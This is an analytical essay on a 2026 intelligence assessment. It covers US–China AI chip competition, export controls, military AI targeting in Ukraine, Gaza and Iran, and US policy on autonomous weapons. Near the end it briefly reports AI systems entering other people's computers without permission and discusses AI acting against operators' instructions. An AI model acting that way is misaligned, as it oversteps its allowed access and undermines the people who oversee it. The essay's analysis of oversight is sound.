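Newcomers struggle to break into advanced chipmaking partly because larger dies (single pieces of silicon) are more likely to contain a fatal defect. The share of dies that work falls exponentially as their area grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a factory leaves an average of one fatal defect in every five square centimeters. About 45 percent of dies measuring 400 square millimeters would work, but only about 26 percent of dies measuring 665. Epoch AI reports that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, cut its logic dies from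 about 665 to about 400 square millimeters as it came to rely less on TSMC and more on SMIC, the leading manufacturer in mainland China. Epoch thinks Huawei probably did this to get more working chips from a less mature process.

Taiwan's role in chipmaking means that its security also matters for AI. ODNI writes that a conflict there "may disrupt U.S. access to trade and semiconductor technology", which is softer than the previous year's "would disrupt". A war that stopped TSMC's factories would cut off most new Nvidia chips, while Huawei might lose less because more of its production is on the mainland. American companies would keep the chips they had already installed, so their lead would probably shrink over several years rather than disappear immediately.

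### What the agencies wrote about Chinese chips in 2025

The 2025 assessment gave much more detail. ODNI reported that China had used deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines it already owned to make 7-nanometer chips for phones and cryptocurrency mining. "7-nanometer" names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. The agencies expected China to struggle to make high-quality chips of this kind in large numbers without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. DUV light has a longer wavelength than EUV light, so a factory has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Chinese researchers were looking for ways to reach 3 nanometers with the older machines.

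The agencies also reported China's strength in older logic chips, of 28 nanometers and up, which go into cars, appliances and many military systems. China had 39.3 percent of the world's capacity to make them. The agencies also noted that in December 2024 Beijing retaliated against US controls on chips and chip-making equipment by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chipmaking.

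In 2026 the agencies replaced their 2025 account with general remarks about precision and "few regions". They mention export controls as a problem for Russia's space industry but not in the passage on AI chips. The 2025 account didn't need replacing. According to Epoch, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half the density of the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometers before the end of the decade. If anything, the 2025 account was incomplete, because it covered only logic chips and memory was the tightest limit on Huawei in 2026.

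### Huawei's output

Epoch compares the two companies by converting their chips into "H100-equivalents", multiples of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips expected in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| 2026 output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of 4-bit operations a second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |

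Huawei's output of computing power for 2026 comes to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) gives the same result as roughly 25 times less computing power. These figures use the chips' rated speeds, and Epoch believes the real gap is wider because Nvidia's more mature software keeps more of each chip in use.

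Huawei also depends on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its main chip in 2025, found logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In Epoch's median estimate for 2026, about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Half of all the chips use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory instead of HBM. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

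Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's for running models. If the newest version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it moves as much data to and from memory per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also links 384 chips into one fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. These strengths help a country more with spreading AI through its economy than with training the largest model.

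DeepSeek is the best-known test of Huawei's hardware. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that DeepSeek still ran most of its work for users on Western chips and that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of its next model. Huawei has since made progress. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had handled post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a vast body of text. The source was the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in Huawei's success. Post-training usually takes far less computing power than the first stage, so the result does not show that Huawei's chips could have trained the model from scratch.

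DeepSeek now plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of Ascend 950DT chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Epoch's estimates for a building that will use the same chip imply that a gigawatt would power roughly 560,000 of them. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 320,000 in 2026, so DeepSeek could not fill the site before 2027 even if it could buy every one.

### A large Chinese data center and the largest American one

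Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites. It has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Cottier and Bye's study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

They began with satellite images. Computers turn electricity into heat, so the size and number of cooling units on a roof indicate how much power a building can use. They left out one zone with too little cooling for AI chips, and they took blurred fan blades and water vapor above the cooling towers as signs that a building was running. They then estimated which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. They did not count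 the chips directly, and the range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000.

The effect on training is easiest to see with an example. The time a training run takes is

*operations needed ÷ (the site's peak speed × the share of that speed the chips reach)*

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's peak speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 181 days at Horinger and about 13 days at Colossus 2, which has 14 times the capacity.

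The calculation assumes that each site uses all its chips for one run, that both use the same numerical precision, and that both are equally efficient. The last assumption favors Huawei. If its chips reached 30 percent of their peak and the American ones reached 40 percent, the run on Huawei's chips would take about 241 days, nearly 19 times as long as the American run. The uncertainty about Horinger matters even more. With the estimate for Colossus 2 held fixed, the ratio could be anywhere from 8 to 31.

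In practice, a Chinese developer would train a smaller model, find a more efficient method or use several sites rather than wait half a year for a run that a rival could finish in two weeks. That may help explain how Chinese models can be only months behind with so much less hardware. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but comparing single sites doesn't measure the two countries' total capacity. Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's doesn't measure it either, since Nvidia sells to many countries and Chinese companies have other chips.

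RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) recommends measuring total capacity. The commentary predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones during 2025 and argued that the real American advantage was owning far more, and better, chips. The prediction was wrong, but the argument about chips has held up. Epoch expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

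### Two years of changing export rules

US policy on selling chips to China has been inconsistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits. It reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

The administration then allowed sales of the more powerful H200. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes an arrangement between President Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, under which the chips passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security approved licenses to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records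 Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

If most of the approved chips were H200s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s, the department approved roughly as much computing power in six months as Huawei will make in all of 2026. But the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", and few chips arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) called deliveries negligible as late as July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Beijing approved imports case by case. Each company could reportedly have up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

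Commerce officials disagreed on how quickly to approve the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) says he sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies. That article relays The Information's reporting, so the two are a single account from unnamed sources.

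The trade ended in November, at least for now. Washington issued new export rules on 16 November, and the next day Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company would stop selling H200s in China. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in its latest quarter, but the company left Chinese data centers out of its next forecast.

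### Smuggling and Huang's testimony

Huang left his post in November and returned to it before testifying to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told its chairman, Tim Scott (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China, though he had reportedly told House lawmakers something similar in private two days earlier.

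His two statements can both be true, because a company can follow the rules on a sale and still lose track of the computers when the buyer resells them. The dispute is over what Nvidia knew, and much of it concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that officials are investigating over smuggling. Huang had an undisclosed relationship with one of Megaspeed's former executives. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what the government told Nvidia about Megaspeed. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

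Huang's admission is strong evidence that smuggling happens, since it went against his company's interest, but it doesn't show how much is smuggled. Smugglers bring in memory as well as finished computers. Epoch estimates that smuggled memory will go into at least 80,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026, and into some of another 430,000 that draw on both the stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025. It also calculates that even if China smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its entire domestic supply in 2028, Huawei would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

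Chinese developers can also use American chips without importing them. In his opening statement, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and called this unacceptable (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Yet the H200 allowances for ByteDance and Tencent left most of the chips outside the mainland, so American licenses themselves allowed some offshore use. Satellite pictures of Inner Mongolia show none of this capacity, so comparisons of Chinese sites with American ones understate what Chinese companies can use.

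### The case for selling and the case against

Huang has argued for years that the United States should not give up the Chinese market, and in April 2026 he called doing so "a disservice to our country". He says developers who build on Nvidia's hardware and software stay within an American system, while a ban pushes them toward Huawei. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, lends this some support. It describes Chinese chips starting to run and train popular models, and raises the possibility of the center of the global AI ecosystem moving to China.

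Chip sales can also be used in bargaining. SemiAnalysis reports that Lutnick justified resuming Nvidia's sales as a way to get China to restart shipments of materials that American industry needs. That fits the pattern the agencies described in 2025, in which China answered chip controls with bans on metals.

Opponents reply that chips are what China lacks most. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if China bought three million H200s in 2026, its own factories could not match that much computing power before 2028 or 2029, and that Chinese laboratories could use the chips to close the gap with American models. Deliveries were far below three million, so Washington and Beijing avoided that risk. The article also goes too far in claiming that Huawei would produce less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased its output a hundredfold by 2027. By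 Epoch's figures, a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 output.

Still, the opponents have the better argument in the short term. In September 2026 Huawei put off selling AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). When Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 that reaches China adds to the country's supply and displaces almost nothing. The shortage also keeps Huawei from competing seriously with Nvidia in other countries for now.

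The influence argument may be stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. If those developers permanently lose access to American chips, they will have to fix the Chinese software, and Nvidia will lose its software advantage. But Beijing wants independence from American technology in any case and has limited imports even when Washington allowed them. American sales could slow the shift to domestic chips but are unlikely to stop it.

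### Federal research funding

Kozlowskyj raises a different objection, that cuts to federal technology research directly contradict the agencies' view that leadership in AI and chips is vital to national security. She also writes that the agencies "called for" more domestic chip production and sustained investment in AI. This overstates their report. The agencies describe domestic chip production as a priority for several countries but do not recommend any spending.

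Budget figures, which Kozlowskyj does not give, support only part of her criticism. For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked for about $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research in computing and had been receiving about $9 billion. Congress refused most of the cut and provided about $8.75 billion in a law that the president signed in January 2026, three months before Kozlowskyj wrote. The administration's proposal therefore conflicted with the agencies' assessment, but the foundation's budget fell by only about 3 percent.

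The White House had also proposed to keep funding for AI and quantum computing research at existing levels while cutting other fields. This only partly resolves the alleged contradiction, because AI draws on mathematics, engineering and materials science, and universities use the same grants to train researchers whom companies later hire.

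## AI in recent wars

Governments compete for advanced chips partly because of AI's military uses. ODNI does not name the recent conflicts in which AI has been used "to influence targeting and streamline decisionmaking". The best-documented candidates are Russia's war in Ukraine, Israel's war in Gaza, and the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, two weeks before the agencies' cutoff.

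The claim that AI influenced targeting holds for all three wars, but it sets a low bar, because moving a single building up a target list would count as influence. The "significant shift" in warfare that the agencies see is harder to establish, because most of the figures come from the armies that use these systems and the companies that sell them.

### What military AI does

Military AI systems differ mainly in how much of the choice of target they leave to people.

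| What the software does | What it produces | Who picks the target | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts intelligence | Labels on video, a shared map | Analysts and commanders | Ukraine, Gaza, Iran |
| Proposes targets | A ranked list of people or places | Officers, from the list | Gaza, Iran |
| Guides a weapon to a chosen target | Steering at the end of the flight | A pilot | Ukraine |
| Selects and attacks targets itself | An attack | The weapon | Ukraine, on a manufacturer's word |

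The agencies' wording fits software that sorts intelligence or proposes targets, and armies were using such software well before 2026. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes AI as integral to modernizing targeting in the American, Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian and British forces, and only the scale and pace of the Iran campaign as new.

### Ukraine

Drone video is the main source of data for military AI in Ukraine. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered about two million hours of footage by late 2024, its founder told Reuters. Developers can use such footage to train software to recognize vehicles and positions.

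The most common AI in Ukrainian weapons only steers a drone toward a target the pilot has already chosen. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, as does terrain when the drone flies low, so the pilot may lose control just before impact. With guidance software, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers toward it.

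Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, however, and success rates vary with the weather, the crew and the jamming.

Software is worse at finding targets on its own. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer, Matviyuk, who said that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times for the article said a person makes the final decision to strike. However, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its Scout drones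 had attacked targets without human involvement on a small scale. This is the manufacturer's own account, and it does not show that such attacks have become common.

There is no published figure for how much harm AI has done to civilians in Ukraine. United Nations monitors found that short-range drones killed and injured more civilians there in January 2025 than any other weapon, but human pilots steer most of these drones by camera.

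The agencies were more specific in their 2025 report, which, according to Defense One, emphasized Russia's pioneering use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones.

### Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli army used software to propose people and buildings as targets. Most of what is public about Lavender, the system that proposed people, comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to Yuval Abraham of the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024.

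According to the officers, Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It had learned the characteristics of known militants, such as membership of the same chat groups, and it scored each resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. An officer approved each target, but some said they spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man.

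The officers also described the only known accuracy test. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were linked to a militant group. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The army denies that it uses AI to identify militants. It calls Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and says its analysts examine every target independently. Outsiders cannot verify either account because they have no records from the system.

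A system called the Gospel recommended buildings for the Israeli army to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army used to produce 50 a year in Gaza. He was praising the system, and his figure counts proposed targets, only about half of which the army attacked.

The officers said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it killed. Commanders set that limit, so many of the civilian deaths they described would have occurred even with perfect software. But such a limit allows far more civilian deaths when the software's target list has 37,000 names than when it has a few hundred.

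### Iran and the Maven Smart System

The main American system in the Iran war was the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to get through drone video that nobody had time to watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

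1. Maven gathers drone and satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around possible targets, and analysts confirm or reject the labels.
3. Planners generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. Anthropic's language model Claude helped with this in Iran.
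4. The system proposes aircraft or other units for each strike, comparing distance, fuel and time.
5. After an officer orders the strike, Maven displays the damage reports and can produce a new list.

Maven sorts intelligence and proposes targets, but there is no public evidence that it orders strikes by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

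*Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the normal process for approving targets. Staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that Maven also uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If a lawyer relies on that evaluation, the legal review is less independent of the system that proposed the target.

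People also did much of the work before Maven produced a list. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of potential targets, and analysts may designate a building as a target years in advance. Planners then use Maven to build lists from that database, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. An analyst may therefore have chosen a target on an "AI-generated" list long before the software ranked it, and ranking may be all the software did.

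### How much faster Maven made the campaign

CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before, but gives no source for the earlier figure. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, said image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and language models had made it another five times faster. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran.

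In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, the soldiers in the exercises did not face an enemy that was hiding, jamming their signals or shooting back.

Figures that Central Command and the White House released give a rough idea of the pace in the war itself.

| Days of the war | Targets US forces struck | Average per day |
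|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1,000 | more than 1,000 |
| 2–12 | about 4,500 | about 410 |
| 13–38 | about 7,500 | about 290 |

The campaign's pace was fastest on the first day, when American forces could work through a list prepared in peacetime, and it fell as they needed new targets. The pace should have held up better if Maven's ability to find targets had been the limit. Munitions may also have run short, and the easiest targets were gone. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July Cooper had told Washington the list was "mostly exhausted".

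Even so, *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, found that American and Israeli forces together hit more targets per day in the opening days of the Iran campaign than in any of their other campaigns in recent decades. The Israeli army had hit about half as many at the start of the war in Gaza.

Maven's contribution is difficult to separate from that of two large air forces with years to prepare. Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, so there is no comparable set of strikes made without it.

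### Accuracy and the school at Minab

The only public accuracy figures for Maven predate the war. Pentagon data from 2024 showed that it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since. The figures also measure how well Maven labels objects in images, so they don't cover errors like the worst known one of the war, which began with an old record.

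On the first morning, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) identified by name at least 157 people who died there, 123 of them children. An Iranian prosecutor counted 156 dead, fewer than the 168 state media first reported. The building had once belonged to a naval base, but a wall had separated the two since about 2015, and satellite images showed a play area by 2017.

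A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault, probably because of outdated targeting data. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders went ahead despite notices in the databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked in a letter why the military had not taken the school off its target list, although American intelligence had advised doing so years earlier.

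Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and a former senior defense official told the Post that the site had probably been on a target list already. The strike is therefore a poor example of AI choosing the wrong building, but Maven may still have contributed. Software that ranks thousands of old entries and supplies their coordinates can lead to a strike based on an outdated record before anyone checks it again. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said he had warned since its early days that getting current and accurate data was the biggest challenge.

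AI might also have caught the mistake, since software that can count vehicles in a satellite image could presumably flag a playground on a supposed naval base. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, nine months after the strike.

### Civilian deaths in Iran

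Estimates of deaths in the war as a whole differ widely. *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, reports two counts. HRANA, a US-based group, documented 3,636 deaths by 7 April, including 1,701 civilians and 714 people it could not classify. Hengaw, based in Norway, counted at least 7,650 deaths over 40 days, including 1,030 civilians. Civilians therefore make up at least 47 percent of the deaths in HRANA's count and 13.5 percent in Hengaw's. HRANA believes it missed many military deaths, which would explain part of the difference.

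Neither count separates American strikes from Israeli ones or shows which targets software had proposed. The pattern of harm is more informative. ACLED, a group that records political violence, found in *Daily updates on the conflict unfolding in Iran and the wider region* that the most common kind of incident involved blast from strikes on police, militia and government buildings in crowded areas. In many cases the occupants had already moved out. The attackers had hit the buildings they meant to hit, so better target recognition would not have helped. Smaller bombs might have reduced the harm, as might deciding that an empty police station was not worth the risk to people nearby.

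WYSU (2026) reported that the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which help draw up no-strike lists and suggest smaller weapons, had lost 90 percent of their staff under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. This makes it harder to attribute the harm to the software, because the armed forces were speeding up targeting while cutting the people who checked it.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation into Maven's early use in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the system arrived and found no evidence that the system reduced harm. The rise may have had other causes. The lack of evidence is still awkward for those who promote AI targeting as more precise, because the Pentagon has the records that could prove them right.

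### Whether AI has changed war

The case that AI has changed war is mainly that it makes operations faster and lets fewer people run them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that commanders used to move information by hand among eight or nine systems and can now go from finding a target to attacking it in a single system. That fits the phrase "streamline decisionmaking". If 20 people really can do the work of 2,000, much smaller armed forces could run a large air campaign, provided they had the aircraft and missiles.

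Aircraft and missiles are expensive, and the threat assessment's military section puts more weight on quantity. ODNI writes that armed forces cannot keep replacing costly high-end weapons in a long, intense war, and that some combatants have made up for a lack of sophistication with large numbers of cheap, low-tech ones. Ukraine is the best example. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, even though most drones that Ukrainian pilots flew by video link never reached their targets. Guidance software makes these drones more useful, but they had changed the front line before such software was common.

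The results in Iran also give reason to doubt the value of faster targeting. It should help most against moving targets such as truck-mounted missile launchers, yet RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* cites reported American assessments that Iran could still field up to 70 percent of its prewar mobile launchers. In late November, nearly nine months after a campaign that hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz.

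The agencies' use of the word "nature" causes much of the tension with their view that the principles of warfare are unchanged. Military writers usually use "nature" for what stays the same in war, such as violence, chance and political purpose, and "character" for what changes with technology.

AI has not changed the need for every operation to serve a clear and achievable goal, which American doctrine calls the "objective" and lists first among its principles. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory", a mistake about the objective that targeting software could not correct. The evidence supports the claim that AI has sped up target selection and reduced the staff it needs, but it doesn't yet show that AI decides who wins.

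### The advantage of adopting AI first

An article in The Cipher Brief argues that the advantage in military AI goes to whoever adopts it fastest. Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, but armed forces need years to turn a new model into something useful in battle, so a short lead in models is "effectively meaningless" to the military. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, says in the article that once models are "good enough", what matters is speed of deployment, operational data and links to command systems. The article concludes that China is better placed because the Chinese government can direct civilian companies to work for its armed forces, while the US government has to legislate. Hegseth took a similar view of speed in his January 2026 AI strategy, which said that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly.

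The premise about delay is sound, since Project Maven started in 2017, nine years before the Iran campaign. But the same delay applies to China. Its government can assign companies to military work quickly, but its armed forces would still need clean data, trained staff and systems that work together. Estes names the gap between a prototype and "trusted operational use" as the Pentagon's biggest obstacle, and there is no obvious reason why the Chinese military would avoid the same problem.

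The Iran war also offers weak support for adopting military AI before rivals do. The United States probably had the most advanced targeting software any country had used in a major war, and its opponent had far weaker forces, but it did not get a quick victory. Haste also contributed to what went wrong at Minab.

Defenders of the argument could reply that the war with Iran was a poor test of it, because the American difficulty there was political. A war between equals might be decided in the first few days, for example by which side finds and sinks the other's ships near Taiwan, and speed could well matter more. But a capable opponent would also jam communications links, feed the software false targets and cut off the remote data centers on which many models depend.

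Any lead in military AI would probably be short, judging by the war in Ukraine. Both sides there adapt within weeks, so an army that adopts a tool first may have to replace it before its rival has copied it. The ability to keep adapting during a war is probably worth more than a head start. Nobody knows how good China would be at this, because its armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979.

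## The warning that humans must keep control

Armies that change their weapons every few weeks have little time to test them, and the intelligence agencies asked for care before military AI spreads further. Their two sentences on the subject are vague about what might go wrong, and Gabbard's testimony was more alarming but only slightly clearer. Within months, however, AI companies disclosed cases of their systems entering other people's computers without permission.

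### What each sentence supports

People can lose control of AI in at least three ways. Someone may use a working system for a harmful purpose. A weapon may attack a target that no person has approved. Or a system may act against the instructions of the people running it. These problems need different remedies. Making AI follow instructions more reliably would not satisfy critics of autonomous weapons, who object even when a weapon hits exactly what its designers intended. Banning those weapons would not stop an AI office assistant from breaking into a database.

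| Wording | Misuse by people | Weapons attacking without approval | AI acting against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report: control of "how AI is used" | yes | possibly | no |
| Report: "control of the machines" | no | yes | yes |
| Report: "careful human engineering" against the "risk of AI autonomy" | no | yes | possibly |
| Gabbard: machines that may "autonomously violate" Americans' interests | no | possibly | yes |

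ODNI applies the sentence about engineering to "these applications", which include weapons design, cyber operations and intelligence analysis as well as targeting and uncrewed vehicles. Even an analysis tool, which cannot fire a weapon, could take steps that nobody asked for. Engineering does little to prevent misuse, since a well-built system will also work well for someone with bad intentions.

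Gabbard wanted humans to stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She more likely meant machines that escape human control altogether than an enemy's drones, which could violate those interests while obeying the enemy. Foreign officers already control those drones, so a call for humans to "remain in control" would be an odd response to them. In the House, Gabbard labeled her claims about China as the agencies' assessment, but not this warning. The missing label may mean nothing, because she had told the committee that everything in her briefing came from the agencies. It may also mean that the warning was advice and not an agreed judgment. She said only that machines "may" pose this threat, without indicating how likely she thought it was.

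The appeal for human control appears to be new in 2026. Among earlier warnings, Clapper's 2016 worries about accidents and erratic trading algorithms came closest. In 2024 the agencies listed "unintended consequences" such as deepfakes and chemical weapons, but most of these would be deliberate uses of AI. The 2025 report focused on what China and Russia might do with the technology.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

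The United States does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, although news reports often claim that it does. The Congressional Research Service (2026) pointed this out in its *Defense Primer* a week after the threat assessment appeared. The governing document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how advanced the technology is.

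| Category | Common name | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | human in the loop | Selects the target or group of targets, which the weapon may then reach by itself |
| Supervised autonomous | human on the loop | Watches the weapon and can stop an attack |
| Autonomous | human out of the loop | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets without further help |

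All three must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible so that the level of judgment can vary with the weapon and circumstances. Judgment also differs from control. A commander exercises judgment by studying an area, deciding that an autonomous weapon can lawfully operate there and launching it, even if nobody can steer it afterwards. Read literally, the agencies' demand that humans "maintain control of the machines" is therefore stricter than Pentagon policy.

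The directive requires developers to show that a weapon works against an adversary who is trying to defeat it, and that it stays within the time and area its commander set. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or get input from its operator. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, it must be tested again. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need", but must now tell Congress.

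These rules do not cover cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons. They probably also exclude software that proposes targets for people to approve, however much it shapes the decision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole process of finding and striking a target as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. They worry about accidents, about who would be responsible for an unlawful killing, and about whether software can distinguish civilians from soldiers. American officials reply that automated targeting could spare civilians by hitting military objectives more accurately. It might, but only if the weapon has selected the right target. The more practical military argument is that an autonomous weapon can keep working when jamming cuts its link to the operator.

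### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Less than three weeks before the agencies published their appeal for human control, the administration cut off Anthropic, an AI supplier that had refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) traces the dispute to press reports that Anthropic had asked how the Pentagon was using its model Claude. Officials feared that the company might try to restrict military uses and asked AI suppliers to allow "all lawful purposes", which would include autonomous weapons because Directive 3000.09 permits them.

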